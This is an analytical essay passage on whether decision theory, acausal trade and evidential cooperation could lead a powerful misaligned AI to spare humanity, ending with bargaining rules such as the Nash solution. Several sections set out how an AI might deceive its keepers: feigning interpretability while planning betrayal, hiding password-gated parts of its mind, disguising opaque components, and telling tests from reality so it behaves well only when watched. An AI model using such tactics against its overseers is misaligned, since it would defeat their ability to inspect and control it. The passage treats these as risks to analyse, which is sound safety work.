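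Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* describes a case where the contents of the boxes don't depend on the agent's choice at all. An entity called Omicron puts $1 million in the first box regardless of what it expects the agent to do, so an LDT agent takes both boxes. This surprises a CDT agent who has heard that LDT agents take only one. LDT agents take only the first box when its contents depend on their doing so.

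*Functional Decision Theory* calls the relevant link "subjunctive dependence". Two calculators working out the same sum will show the same answer unless one of them makes an error, though neither affects the other. A prediction depends on the agent's choice in the same way, unless the predictor makes an error. Statistical correlation alone is not enough. If Omicron happened to be generous in a town where most people take one box, one-boxers would find more money on average, but a resident who left the second box behind would simply lose $1,000. (Whether correlation could give a weak party influence without any checking is a separate question, on which EDT and LDT can disagree.)

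### The rock marked "cooperate"

In Soares's second example, an LDT agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The agent defects because the rock does the same thing whatever the agent does, and with the payoffs from the earlier game against a copy, the agent gets 10 by defecting and 7 by cooperating.

This could change if the agent also expected to meet others who cared how it treated rocks. Soares imagines that a tenth of its opponents are rocks and the rest cooperate only with agents who cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 7 every time. One that exploits the rocks gets 10 from them and 4 from everyone else, for an average of 4.6, so cooperating with the rocks is better. With these payoffs, exploiting the rocks is better only if they make up more than half of the agent's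 opponents. The argument also requires that the other players can tell how the agent would treat a rock.

Soares doesn't think this protects humans. He weights opponents by how many paperclips they could provide. In his example, people who behave like rocks control half of the reachable universe. He doubts that many aliens would object to an AI exploiting these people, or that those who did could offer enough to make up for half a universe. But if the humans wanted only a planet, the objectors would need to offer only a little more than a planet.

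One commenter on the post argues that humanity is like the rock, because people currently decide whether to build an AI without being able to make that decision depend on how the AI would treat them. Another recalls that Yudkowsky once seemed to suggest that smart players would cooperate with less smart ones. Yudkowsky replied that by a "dumb player" he had meant one that couldn't compute certain pseudorandom numbers but could otherwise simulate the other players faithfully, not one as limited as a human. He thinks advanced LDT agents coordinate well with each other, but less well with us.

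### Releasing an AI on a guess

The humans in Soares's main case do have something to offer, because they control whether a boxed AI that wants paperclips gets out. The AI gets nothing if they never release it, and half the universe if they release it and it keeps a deal. Soares expects that such an AI would hack its keepers, or that a careless institution would release it because a competitor was close behind. But for the sake of argument, he grants that nobody can hack these humans and that the decision is theirs.

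The humans look through the AI's code. They don't fully understand it, and they understand even less about the mind it will later become, but it looks to them like an LDT agent. They guess there is a 50% chance it will give them half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe in expectation, which sounds better than what they would get from the next AI somebody builds, so they let it out.

After it has finished expanding, the AI considers whether they would have acted differently if it had been going to betray them. They would not have, because many treacherous AIs would have looked the same to them, and they would have released any of these on the same reasoning. The AI therefore loses nothing by betraying them and gets twice as many paperclips.

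A little algebra shows what the humans would have needed. Suppose they release an AI that would keep its promise with probability a, and one that would break it with probability b. If they ask for a share s of the universe, an AI with linear values does better to keep the promise when

a(1 − s) > b.

In Soares's case a equals b, so no request works, however small. To get half the universe, the humans must be more than twice as likely to release a faithful AI as a treacherous one. If they always release a faithful AI, the condition becomes 1 − b > s, so their chance of catching a treacherous AI must be greater than the share they ask for. With a 1% chance of catching one, they could ask for anything under 1% of the universe.

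The humans also have to be able to judge this particular AI. Soares accepts that humans would probably approve well-meaning AIs more often than dangerous ones, but he says this is the wrong comparison. The AI's code is fixed, so it cares whether the decision to release an AI with exactly that code depends on what it will do. *When to take one box, when to take two* points out a similar doubt in Newcomb's problem. Even if the predictor is right about 90% of people, an agent might reason that it has some unusual trait, shared by fewer than 10% of people, that makes the predictor's record with everyone else irrelevant. An AI with a mind unlike any its keepers have studied would have more reason to think this than most people do.

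### An AI that only strong partners can read

If humans would refuse to release an AI they couldn't understand, the AI has a reason to make itself understandable. Soares accepts this, but says the AI has an even stronger reason to seem understandable while planning to cheat. If an AI's mind is a huge mass of numbers with parts nobody can interpret, a traitor could make every argument an honest AI could make.

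He also thinks the AI could keep its promises to some partners and break them to others. Suppose it adds a few extra parts to its mind, in places humans can't interpret. The humans understand most of what they see and conclude that the AI is probably trustworthy. A superintelligent alien looks at the same mind and sees that the AI will cooperate only with those who can read it well enough to find a password. The alien finds the password and the two cooperate, but the AI defects against the humans because they didn't find it.

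The humans here are weak because they can't understand the AI, whatever their resources. If they controlled ten times as much, they would lose ten times as much. The AI can cheat them and still be a reliable partner to anyone who can understand it.

This strategy may drive away some potential partners. Some might reject an AI with a hidden password on principle, and others might be barely able to understand its mind even without the added complexity. Soares doubts that the AI would lose half a universe's worth of trade in this way, but he says he doesn't know how much opacity it would settle on. The balance could be different for a small request. If humans want only one planet, cheating them saves the AI only that planet, which might not be worth losing even a few partners of middling ability.

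Humans could also refuse to release any AI with parts they can't follow. Soares says he would do this himself, after making sure he could see all of the AI's mind. The AI would then have to give up its obscure parts or stay confined. But the humans would have to keep to their rule while competitors were catching up. They would also have to recognise obscure parts, which an AI with control over its own mind might disguise as simple ones.

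### Could the AI be sure that nobody checked?

A small request needs only a small gap, so Soares imagines an opponent asking about a single star system, which the opponent puts at about 10<sup>−24</sup> of the reachable universe. The opponent asks whether the AI could really become so confident that the humans' decision didn't depend on its conduct that it would refuse to give up even that much.

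Soares thinks a superintelligence could get the evidence it would need, which he compares to about 75 independent coin tosses, or odds of about 2<sup>75</sup> to 1. (A factor of 10<sup>24</sup> is closer to 80 tosses, but this makes little difference to the argument.) If it were willing to use about a star's worth of resources to study humans, it could scan their brains, find out which parts of the code they had looked at and notice that they had missed the password. Soares points out that the AI would be becoming confident of something true, which makes such odds easier to reach than humans tend to think.

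Here the number measures how sure the AI can become, after the event, that one group of people did not check it properly, whereas in his claim about quantum branches it measured how rare the survivors might be.

Soares presents this as a guess, and it seems most plausible when the humans only skimmed the code and hoped for the best. Even then, to be confident at odds of 2<sup>75</sup> to 1, the AI would have to rule out that the whole scene was staged for it. Brain scans wouldn't help much, since whoever staged the scene could have arranged the brains too.

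The argument is also harder to apply if humans sometimes check properly. Suppose one in a hundred groups of inspectors looks in the right place. The AI could adopt a policy of rewarding only those groups, since it could find out afterwards which ones they were. If the successful inspectors accept this policy, the other 99 groups get nothing. But the successful inspectors can read the policy, and they could refuse to release any AI that planned to cheat people who hadn't looked properly. The AI would then risk a 1% chance of staying in the box forever to keep one star system.

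Tax inspections work similarly, because taxpayers have to file before they know whose returns the inspectors will check. For this to work on the AI, the inspectors must be willing to turn down an AI that would have given them something in return, for the sake of people in other possible worlds who looked in the wrong place. The AI must also choose its policy before it knows how the inspection will go. If it can predict the inspectors first, the result may depend on who can commit earlier, as in the agent-simulates-predictor problem in decision theory.

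### Would checking make the deal unnecessary?

Soares has another argument, which applies even if humans can read the AI perfectly. Before accepting a deal, they need to know that the AI will keep its promise and that no hidden part of its mind will later overwrite the commitment. They also need to know that the promise, as the AI represents it, describes something they want. He argues that people who can verify all this could also verify something simpler, that an AI will do good things without a deal, and could build that AI instead.

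He describes how this might work. The humans build a superintelligence with whatever goals it happens to have, and store it on disk unless it writes the code for a new AI. They must be able to verify that the new AI would turn 0.1% of the universe into paperclips and use the other 99.9% for what humanity would want on reflection. If the superintelligence refuses, they try another one. (A commenter objects that the possible AIs could all adopt a policy of refusing such poor terms, since any one of them might be the next to get the offer.)

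Soares's argument is strongest when the humans ask for a good future in general. He imagines people training an AI on examples they have labelled good or bad, including some bad things they labelled good because they looked good. A clever AI that reviews the examples might conclude that its goal is to produce whatever people would label good, including things that only fool them. One commenter replies that a superintelligence would know what people had meant. The commenter agrees, though, that it is difficult to confirm that the AI's commitment uses the right concept, and a deal needs that confirmation.

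A promise to leave people on Earth alive and free is much easier to check in this respect. It could still go wrong, for example if the AI thought freezing people counted as keeping them alive. But humans can list many of the ways someone might break it, and nobody has a comparable list for a promise to do what is good.

Verifying that an AI will leave one planet alone for a billion years is about as hard as verifying that it will leave half the universe alone. In both cases, humans have to know how its distant successors will make decisions and that nothing in its mind will override the commitment. But a much less reliable check is enough for the smaller request.

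People who could verify only a narrow promise therefore couldn't build whatever AI they liked. They might be able to build one that left them alone, but that wouldn't let them build one they could trust to govern well or to decide what to do with a galaxy. A deal could still be worth making, but only if keeping the AI in its box was dangerous or impossible. Otherwise, they would do better to keep studying it than to let it have the rest of the universe.

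A commenter who worked through Soares's list of obstacles reached a similar conclusion. The commenter writes that small bargains seem to work if the box is perfect, nobody can hack the humans, and the humans can fully understand an AI that tries to make itself clear, but calls the obstacles to meeting these conditions "massive". One of the commenter's suggestions is to tell the AI to teach its keepers whatever theory they need to judge the deal, or else stay in the box. Soares worries that every lesson would give the AI another opportunity to fool them. Another commenter thinks that predicting how a future AI would act might be even harder than aligning it directly, in which case nobody should choose this approach.

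Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, suggests a more limited check. Researchers have been looking for ways to get an AI to report what it knows, a problem they call "eliciting latent knowledge". Noosphere89 thinks solving a narrow version of this problem would probably be enough to prevent an AI from fooling humans into a deal, because the humans might only need a truthful answer about whether the AI will keep its promise.

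That would let humans make their side depend on what the AI does, without anyone having to understand the AI's whole mind. But the post assumes that narrow elicitation will work and doesn't show how, even though the answer would have to be reliable on the question where the AI has the most to gain by lying. It also assumes that AIs won't improve so quickly that humans can no longer understand them, and that escaping from a box is harder than Soares and Yudkowsky believe.

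Humans could also test how the AI behaves. In a comment on the same post, Jacob Cannell proposes putting AIs in simulated worlds where they can't learn the concepts they would need to suspect a simulation. Humans would use these tests to judge a type of AI, not the individual AI trained there. They might learn a good deal about how similar AIs tend to develop, but the tests are weaker evidence about what a particular AI will do after it has read the internet and knows that the test is over.

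### Leaving the checking to someone stronger

Soares thinks an AI could tell when it had left such a test. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run, and it offers a convincing account of how the AI came to exist. It might also contain things that are very hard to fake, such as a global stock market reacting to superintelligent trades. A commenter on Soares's post adds that an AI could build a giant computer inside the simulation and use it to factor a very large number. The simulators would need more computing power than the AI to keep up the deception.

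Matolcsi accepts that humans at our present level couldn't fool the AI. His proposal leaves the simulating and the checking to civilisations that succeed at alignment, which would have vast resources and superintelligent allies. Before a simulated AI got its planets, these allies would check whether its commitment to leave humans alone really bound it and all its successors.

The AI would have to make the commitment hold. Matolcsi notes that this might be hard, because the AI would basically have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. He would let it take as long as it needed, and thinks it would want to solve the problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself. But the AI would break the rules if it first ran tests to find out whether it was in a simulation.

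If the AI that takes over in reality can't tell its situation from the simulated one, the same decision procedure produces its behaviour in both, so nobody needs to inspect the real AI. Like the two calculators, the simulated and real AIs give the same answer without affecting each other. An AI that would betray humans in reality would also betray them in the simulation, and the simulators would see this and withhold the reward.

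Soares's arguments about the boxed AI are much weaker against checkers like these. They could find the password as easily as his alien could, and they would refuse to reward an AI that used it to cheat weaker partners. The AI could scan every human brain on Earth and establish that nobody there had understood its code, but it still wouldn't know whether someone outside was watching. The checkers would be able to build an aligned AI, as Soares says, because they would already have built one. They would be making the deal on behalf of people in other worlds who hadn't managed to.

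His conclusion about the humans with the box still stands. If they release an AI on a guess, they give up the one thing they had to trade, and neither the AI's decision theory nor the modesty of their request will restore it. They might still survive through a deal that someone else can enforce. For that deal to work, the successful civilisations must check before they hand over any planets, since an AI that expected its planets regardless would be in the position of the agent facing Omicron. The AI must also remain unsure whether it is in a simulation until it has bound itself. If it can tell sooner that it is in the real world, it can behave well in every simulation and still betray the humans in reality.

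## Does similar reasoning give a weak party influence over a strong one?

The humans in Soares's example lose because they can't tell what the AI will do. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld proposed in 2017, is much less demanding for a weak party. The weak party only has to decide whether to help agents with other values, treating its choice as evidence about what similar reasoners elsewhere will do. It doesn't have to predict the strong party or check on it.

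For example, humans who kept control of their AI have a reason to make some paperclips if doing so raises their estimate of the chance that paperclip maximisers elsewhere spare their makers. A paperclip maximiser likewise has a reason to spare its makers if doing so raises its estimate of the chance that humans elsewhere are making paperclips.

Treutlein thinks humans might be capable of cooperating in this way, whereas trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AIs. But the strong party has to accept the reasoning too. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* is a list of objections and replies that accompanies *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an explainer that Chi Nguyen co-wrote. The list acknowledges that functional decision theory's "logical connection" lacks a clear formalisation, so nobody knows how far it extends from exact copies to agents that are merely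 similar. An AI that follows EDT might therefore see a link to human decisions where an LDT agent sees none.

### When a type of agent gains

In Treutlein's model, each agent belongs to a type, defined by a set of values and a situation. Each type has so many members that one member's actions in its own region hardly affect the total. When an agent compromises, it learns that others of its type probably do the same. It loses mainly through their compromise and benefits from what the other types do.

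Write p(t′ | t) for the probability that an agent of type t gives to any other agent being of type t′. Type t gains from a compromise, or at least doesn't lose, when

Σ p(t′ | t) × (benefit from type t′) ≥ p(t | t) × (loss from type t's own compromise),

where the sum runs over all the other types.

Suppose there are only two types, and a strong agent thinks 10% of other agents are weak and 90% are strong. If it gains g from each weak agent's help and loses l from each strong agent's compromise, the condition for it to compromise is 0.1g ≥ 0.9l. So g must be at least nine times l, because nine strong agents compromise for every weak agent that helps in return.

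Weak agents can still benefit from this. If they hold the same beliefs, they expect nine strong benefactors for every weak agent who makes a sacrifice, so they can give much more than they get from each one and still gain overall. But they can't give up more than they own. In the earlier example, giving up one unit provided 5 units to the other side. A weak agent with 10 units could therefore provide at most 50, so a strong agent would give up at most 50/9, or about 5.6 units, however much it owned.

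Treutlein works through a similar case in which three quarters of agents belong to one type, one quarter belong to another, and everyone knows these proportions. Compromise raises the common type's expected utility from 0.75 to about 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to about 0.39. He chooses the compromise using the Nash bargaining solution, which is one of several possible rules. The rare type still benefits, and its gain is proportionally larger.

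Trade becomes much harder when each side thinks its own type is the common one. Suppose the weak also believe that 90% of agents are like themselves. Each side then needs to receive nine times what it gives up, so every unit given up has to provide at least nine units to the other side. If it provides only five, there is no deal, although five was more than enough when the two sides agreed about how common each type was. Such disagreements could easily arise, because an agent that treats its own existence as evidence will tend to conclude that its type is common.

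A strong agent's doubts about how weak agents reason have the same effect as doubts about how many of them there are. If it thinks only half of the weak agents would reciprocate, it should count them as 5% of the population instead of 10%, and they would have to give it 18 times what it gives up.

### The double decrease

Treutlein's comparison of square-root and logarithmic returns comes from two toy models, each with two equally placed types. Each agent believes that another agent is of the other type with probability q and of its own type with probability 1 − q. When returns grow with the square root of resources, the gain from the compromise, as a fraction of what a type would get alone, is

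√(1 + (q/(1 − q))²) − 1.

For small q this is roughly q²/2. Armstrong noticed the pattern in 2017 and called it a "double decrease". An agent devotes less to a type it considers unlikely, and that type devotes less in return because it is just as doubtful about the agent. The agent then discounts this reduced help by the probability that the helpers exist.

The table shows the results of Treutlein's formulas for both kinds of returns at several values of q, assuming a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

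| Belief in the other type (q) | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With logarithmic returns, a rich agent has already done nearly everything it can for its own values. It loses very little by spending a small share of its resources on another agent's values, where the first units do a great deal of good. A weak party that few others believe in therefore has better prospects with rich partners whose returns diminish steeply.

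Because the paperclip maximiser has linear values, the surplus in a deal with it has to come from something other than diminishing returns on its side, such as the weak party's own diminishing returns or a supply of paperclips that takes unusually few resources to make.

Both toy models also assume that an agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities from different regions. This excludes agents that care about average happiness across the universe, or whose returns diminish over everything that exists rather than within each region. The models also assume that all types start with the same prior beliefs. Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or make the analysis fail altogether.

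### Finding the same decision in different situations

An AI deciding how to use a galaxy's resources and a human planning a career have different options, so it isn't obvious which of the AI's acts corresponds to a given human act. Finnveden suggests in *Asymmetric ECL* that the decision they share could be about how to make decisions.

Each party could follow a procedure for finding a joint policy, which assigns an action to everyone. Each party must expect to do better under this policy than if it had simply pursued its own values. The policy should also divide the gains fairly, waste nothing and be easy for others to arrive at independently. Each party then carries out its own part. The argument for using the procedure doesn't depend on anyone's particular circumstances, so Finnveden thinks that one party's choice to use it may be closely analogous to another's, even if the resulting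 actions are very different.

He illustrates this with a game in which Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the procedure has Bob transfer $2.33, Alice gives up $1 to raise the amount she expects to receive by about $1.17, and Bob gives up $2.33 to raise his by $2.50, so each expects to gain about $0.17. Any transfer between $2 and $2.50 would leave both better off in expectation, but equal gains seem the most natural choice to Finnveden.

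His general condition follows from the same reasoning. Let a be the amount by which Alice thinks her choice raises the probability of Bob's cooperation, and b the amount by which Bob thinks his raises the probability of hers. Suppose Alice provides m units to Bob for each unit she gives up, and Bob provides n to Alice for each of his. If Alice gives up x and Bob gives up y, Alice gains when any > x and Bob gains when bmx > y. If at least one of them can adjust the size of the contribution, a suitable deal exists exactly when

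a × b × m × n > 1.

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

Next, Finnveden makes Alice a paperclip maximiser who can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob, who is far away, wants staples and can make either item for $6. Each has only a 10-percentage-point influence on the other. Alice can make six staples for the price of one paperclip, so m is 6. Bob can make one paperclip for the price of one staple, so n is 1. Multiplying m, n and the two influences gives only 0.06, which is too low for them to trade.

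The result changes if the universe contains a huge number of agents like Alice and a huge number like Bob. Alice's own factory is then a negligible part of what she cares about. The cost of cooperating is that other paperclip maximisers become more likely to cooperate too, and she thinks her influence on each of them is 20 points. She no longer weighs a certain loss against a 10-point influence. She weighs a 20-point influence over her own kind against a 10-point influence over Bob's. If a′ and b′ are the two sides' influences over their own kind, the condition becomes

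(a/a′) × (b/b′) × m × n > 1.

With Finnveden's numbers, this is ½ × ½ × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so the trade is possible.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents on each side, because the terms of a deal can be as unequal as those numbers require. It doesn't depend on wealth either. Wealth limits how large a deal can be, but a poor party can still offer a little in exchange for something small.

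The condition also shows why a small request is more likely to succeed than a large one. Suppose humans value a saved Earth as much as 1,000 planets, and the AI gives up one planet to save it. If one planet from the humans gives the AI one planet's worth of paperclips, then m × n is 1,000, and cooperation is possible if each side's influence over the other is a little more than 3% of its influence over its own kind. But if humans want galaxies, and value each about as much as the AI does, m × n is close to 1. Each side's influence over the other would then have to be as strong as its influence over its own kind, and Finnveden is fairly convinced that this never happens in any reasonable situation.

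He does consider an exception involving humans and AIs. Someone who favours EDT might think that few humans do but many AIs will, and conclude that their choice is stronger evidence about the average AI than about the average human. This would raise one of the two ratios above 1. But the AIs would know that most humans don't follow EDT and would doubt that their own choices are much evidence about human behaviour, which would lower the other ratio. The weak party's confidence can't make up for the strong party's doubts.

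The calculation assumes that all members of a group are in the same position and that everyone knows the relevant figures. Finnveden is optimistic that some variation wouldn't ruin the opportunity. But he is unsure whether a human's rough, good-faith attempt at the procedure is evidence that far more sophisticated agents follow a polished version, since those agents might change it a good deal on reflection. *Implications of ECL* also assumes that the parties, like Critch's two civilisations, care about what happens beyond the region they can affect.

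Nguyen's list of objections includes another way the parties can fail to coordinate: they might start from different ideas of what it means to do nothing. Suppose a distant agent can keep a dollar, keep it and also give us one at no cost, or give it up so that we get ten. We might see the free gift as its default, while it sees the default as giving us nothing. We would then disagree about which of its actions counts as cooperating, and how generous our own equivalent should be.

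*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* answers that many kinds of agent could recognise one very general commitment, to do one's best from now on for the combined values of everyone engaged in ECL. If all agents are in similar positions when they consider this commitment, it doesn't matter how much their later options differ. A commenter replies that intending to help doesn't bind one's future self to help. That future self will face a particular choice, and its decision may be evidence only about agents facing the same choice. Making the commitment more concrete would also make the decision more specific to humans.

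### Do agents correlate mainly with their own kind?

The answer depends on how a party's influence over the other side compares with its influence over its own. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* illustrates this with a million agents who each choose between keeping $1 for their own values and having $3 split equally among everyone's. You and 9,999 others share the same values. Your choice makes each of those others 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same, and each of the 990,000 outsiders 0.1 points more likely. Keeping the dollar brings your values about $21 in expectation, and sharing brings about $30. If your influence on outsiders were half as large, sharing would bring only about $15. The two options break even when your influence on each outsider is about a third of your influence on each member of your group.

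DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that real agents reach this level. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He applies this doubt to humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too. If he is right, a weak party that acts generously mostly gets evidence that agents who share its values are giving resources away.

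Jim Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, makes a similar case at greater length, though he considers DiGiovanni's version better and says he stated his own more strongly than he believed it. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if both accept a suitable decision theory, process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. He thinks even one person might fail to meet these conditions across two different days, if they heard the same argument from different people.

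Buhler compares this to animals that look and behave alike, usually because they share an ancestor, though sometimes because of convergent evolution. He likewise expects most agents whose decisions are linked to have similar origins, which tend to give them similar values. The values of any remaining partners would be very hard to predict. He thinks a human who guesses at those values and acts on the guess is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain anything.

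The usual reply to doubts about weak correlation is that small influences add up. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of influencing each of a billion others, and the chances are reasonably independent, it will almost certainly influence many of them. This answers the worry that the influence is too small to matter, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection. A larger universe contains more agents like oneself as well as more strangers, so the ratio between one's influence over each group stays the same.

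A better reply is that good reasoners tend to converge on similar methods. If there is one correct way to reason, capable agents should tend to find it whatever they value. If there isn't, the methods that work best should still spread among successful agents. Some of these agents will cooperate with their copies and generalise from that to something like ECL. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* uses this argument but takes no position on the size of the ratio, which it calls "highly contested". Nguyen personally believes the ratio is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

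Convergence seems more likely between two superintelligences than between a superintelligence and its makers, who differ from it in almost everything Buhler lists. The objection is therefore especially serious for a weak party, though it doesn't necessarily rule out a small request. If each side had only 1% as much influence over the other as over its own kind, m × n would need to exceed 10,000, so people who would give up more than 10,000 planets to save one Earth could still make a deal. This calculation assumes that influence comes in degrees. If two decisions are either linked or not, as Buhler more simply assumes, the humans might have no partners whose decisions are linked to theirs.

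Defenders of ECL respond to the problem of not knowing whom to help by recommending actions that would benefit many value systems and require only a modest sacrifice. Their main example is trying to make future AIs cooperative towards other values, whether or not those AIs share ours. The weak party then doesn't have to identify a particular partner, and a mistake about whom to help matters less. But any one strong agent also has less reason to respond, since it would receive only a small part of the benefit.

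Distant superintelligences might also have worked out everything about us, including what we will do. Our actions would then look fixed to them, leaving them nothing to influence. Finnveden's condition multiplies their influence over us by our believed influence over them, so the product would be zero however strong our belief was. Updateless reasoning might restore their influence, since it sets such knowledge aside.

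Influence doesn't have to run both ways between the same two agents, though. Suppose Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie, and Charlie influences Alice. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* tentatively concludes that Alice should help Charlie, whose choices are evidence about hers. If everyone follows this rule, Bob helps Alice. Humans might therefore get help from agents who have no use for human help, as long as some third party benefits those agents. Each agent would still have to reason similarly to the next one in the chain.

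### Whose estimate of the correlation counts?

So far, the correlation has been a number that each agent plugs into a formula, but there may be no fact about which agent's number is right.

Suppose Alice thinks Bob will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.3 if she doesn't. If she cooperates, nothing will show whether 0.3 was a good estimate. The same is true of two computer programs, even if each can read the other's code. A program's output is a mathematical fact, but nobody can calculate what one program would have done if the other had produced a different output.

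Agents therefore have to rely on rules of thumb that have worked on questions with checkable answers. Two superintelligences could agree about all the mathematics they can check and still use different rules of thumb for these unanswerable questions. For example, Alice might consider making a commitment that she hopes Bob will match, but decide against it because she predicts that he would react badly. Bob predicts that he would have matched it, and is surprised when she holds back. They both miss out on a beneficial deal, and neither learns of any error, because Alice never made the commitment that would have tested their predictions.

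One remedy would be for the agents to test their rules of thumb on many other problems that do have answers, and give more weight to the rules that predict best. They would have to trust that success on these problems carries over to the disputed correlation, but people often extend methods to new cases this way. An agent could also cooperate occasionally at random and see how the other responds, though this can't help partners who never observe each other.

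Powerful agents may also come to agree about who is correlated with whom without communicating. If a small set of methods predicts complicated programs far better than any other, every superintelligence might discover it and reach much the same view. But agents with different histories could keep disagreeing indefinitely if better prediction always comes from adding further specialised methods.

Treutlein also points out that an agent can't first settle its estimate of how a similar agent would respond to each of its options and then choose. The other agent is doing the same reasoning at the same time, and any commitment the first agent makes along the way can change how the other would respond.

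He also shows that correlated choice rules out little. He uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which nobody expects to do better by acting differently, once they take into account what acting differently would tell them about everyone else. Any outcome that leaves every type at least as well off as when each pursues only its own values can be such an equilibrium. These outcomes include a deal that is generous to the weak, one that gives them almost nothing, and one in which nobody helps anybody.

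Which of these the parties reach depends on what they believe about each other. If the strong party sees no correlation between their choices, the weak party can't correct it, because it can't send an argument or point to its own record of cooperation. A strong party whose methods lead it to conclude that human choices are no evidence about its own has no evidential reason to help, and nothing it later observes is likely to change its mind.

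## How would the gains be divided?

Correlation between two agents' choices can support many deals, so the agents still have to settle on one. Without contact they can't haggle, so they have to work out separately what each should contribute, and they can count on a deal only if both arrive at the same answer. Treutlein suggests that they look for a Schelling point, an answer that each picks because it expects the other to pick it. He thinks a rule for dividing gains is a good candidate if it is simple and follows from principles that very different agents could accept. Rules that human economists have already found have a further advantage, because other civilisations are more likely to have found them too. He admits that this is a judgement about psychology, not a result in game theory.

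Suppose the strong party has 100 units of resources in its region and the weak party has 4 in its own. Either can turn a unit of resources into a unit of its own good or of the other's. The strong party's utility is the total amount of its good across both regions. The weak party's utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of its good in each region. (Treutlein uses a less lopsided version, with 10 units against 5.) Without a deal, the strong party gets a utility of 100 and the weak party gets √4, or 2.

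If the weak party makes x units of the strong party's good and the strong party makes y units of the weak party's, the strong party ends with 100 − y + x and the weak party with √(4 − x) + √y. There is a surplus because the weak party has plenty of its good at home and none in the other region, and the first units in each region are worth the most to it.

To avoid wasting surplus, they should make equal amounts of the weak party's good in the two regions, so that y = 4 − x. If there were 3 units in one region and 1 in the other, evening them out would raise the weak party's payoff from 2.73 to 2.83 without lowering the strong party's. The division then depends on y. If y is 1, the weak party gives 3 units for 1 and its payoff stays at 2, while the strong party gets 102. If y is 2, they swap 2 units for 2, and the weak party gets the whole benefit. Both gain if y is between 1 and 2.

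### Two rules and their axioms

The best-known rule comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Write u₁ and u₂ for the parties' payoffs from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ for their payoffs at the disagreement point. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Nash reached the product by asking what conditions a reasonable rule should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the conditions as four axioms and proves that no other rule satisfies them all:

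- Pareto optimality: no other possible deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals that the rule didn't choose become impossible, its choice stays the same.

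Scale invariance is especially useful for agents who know little about each other, because they don't need a common unit for their values. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack trade some possessions, and Bill gains 12 on his scale while Jack gains 5 on his. This doesn't mean that Bill did better, because Jack's preferences would be the same if all his numbers were doubled. A rule that gives both parties equal gains is not scale invariant. In the example with 100 and 4 units, it would give them 100.61 and 2.61. If the weak party's utilities were all multiplied by ten, the rule would choose a different deal, worth only 2.17 on the weak party's original scale.

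The Nash solution maximises (4 − 2y) × (2√y − 2), which gives √y = (1 + √7)/3, or y of about 1.48. The weak party hands over about 2.52 units in its region in exchange for about 1.48 in the strong party's. The strong party ends with a utility of 101.05 and the weak party with 2.43. To reach 2.43 by itself, the weak party would have needed about 5.9 units instead of 4.

The proof that the axioms lead to this deal is short. Scale invariance permits measuring each party's gain as a multiple of what it gets in the Nash deal, so that the Nash deal becomes the point (1, 1). No possible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and (1, 1) could give a product above 1. All possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require choosing (1, 1) from that larger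 set, and independence of irrelevant alternatives then requires the same choice from the original set.

Critics have mostly attacked this last step. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique rule. They replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom. If new deals become possible, and the best that the other party could hope for stays the same, then a party shouldn't end up with less. Let a₁ and a₂ be the most that each party could get from a deal the other would accept. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal deal that gives both the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

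(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

In the example, the strong party could get at most 102 and the weak party about 2.83. Each gets about 52% of its greatest possible gain, for payoffs of 101.04 and 2.43, which are close to those in the Nash deal.

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution for ECL. He finds the Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms for more than two parties contrived, and thinks many civilisations would discover the idea of maximising a product early. He also reports that searches for academic papers on the Nash solution return more than ten times as many results as searches for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but concedes that this may only be because the Nash solution was published first and had a more famous author. The simplicity of the formula seems much better evidence about distant civilisations than its popularity among economists on Earth.

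Game theorists have also derived the Nash solution from models of how people bargain. Many of these models use alternating offers, which agents without contact can't make. Two others are closer to an acausal deal. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*, derives the solution from a single decision by two players who have only probabilistic beliefs about each other's choice, given three conditions on how they form those beliefs. The other is a game that Nash proposed in 1953, described by Kıbrıs, in which both players state a demand at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, the players usually get their disagreement payoffs but sometimes get what they demanded. As the chance of getting incompatible demands shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

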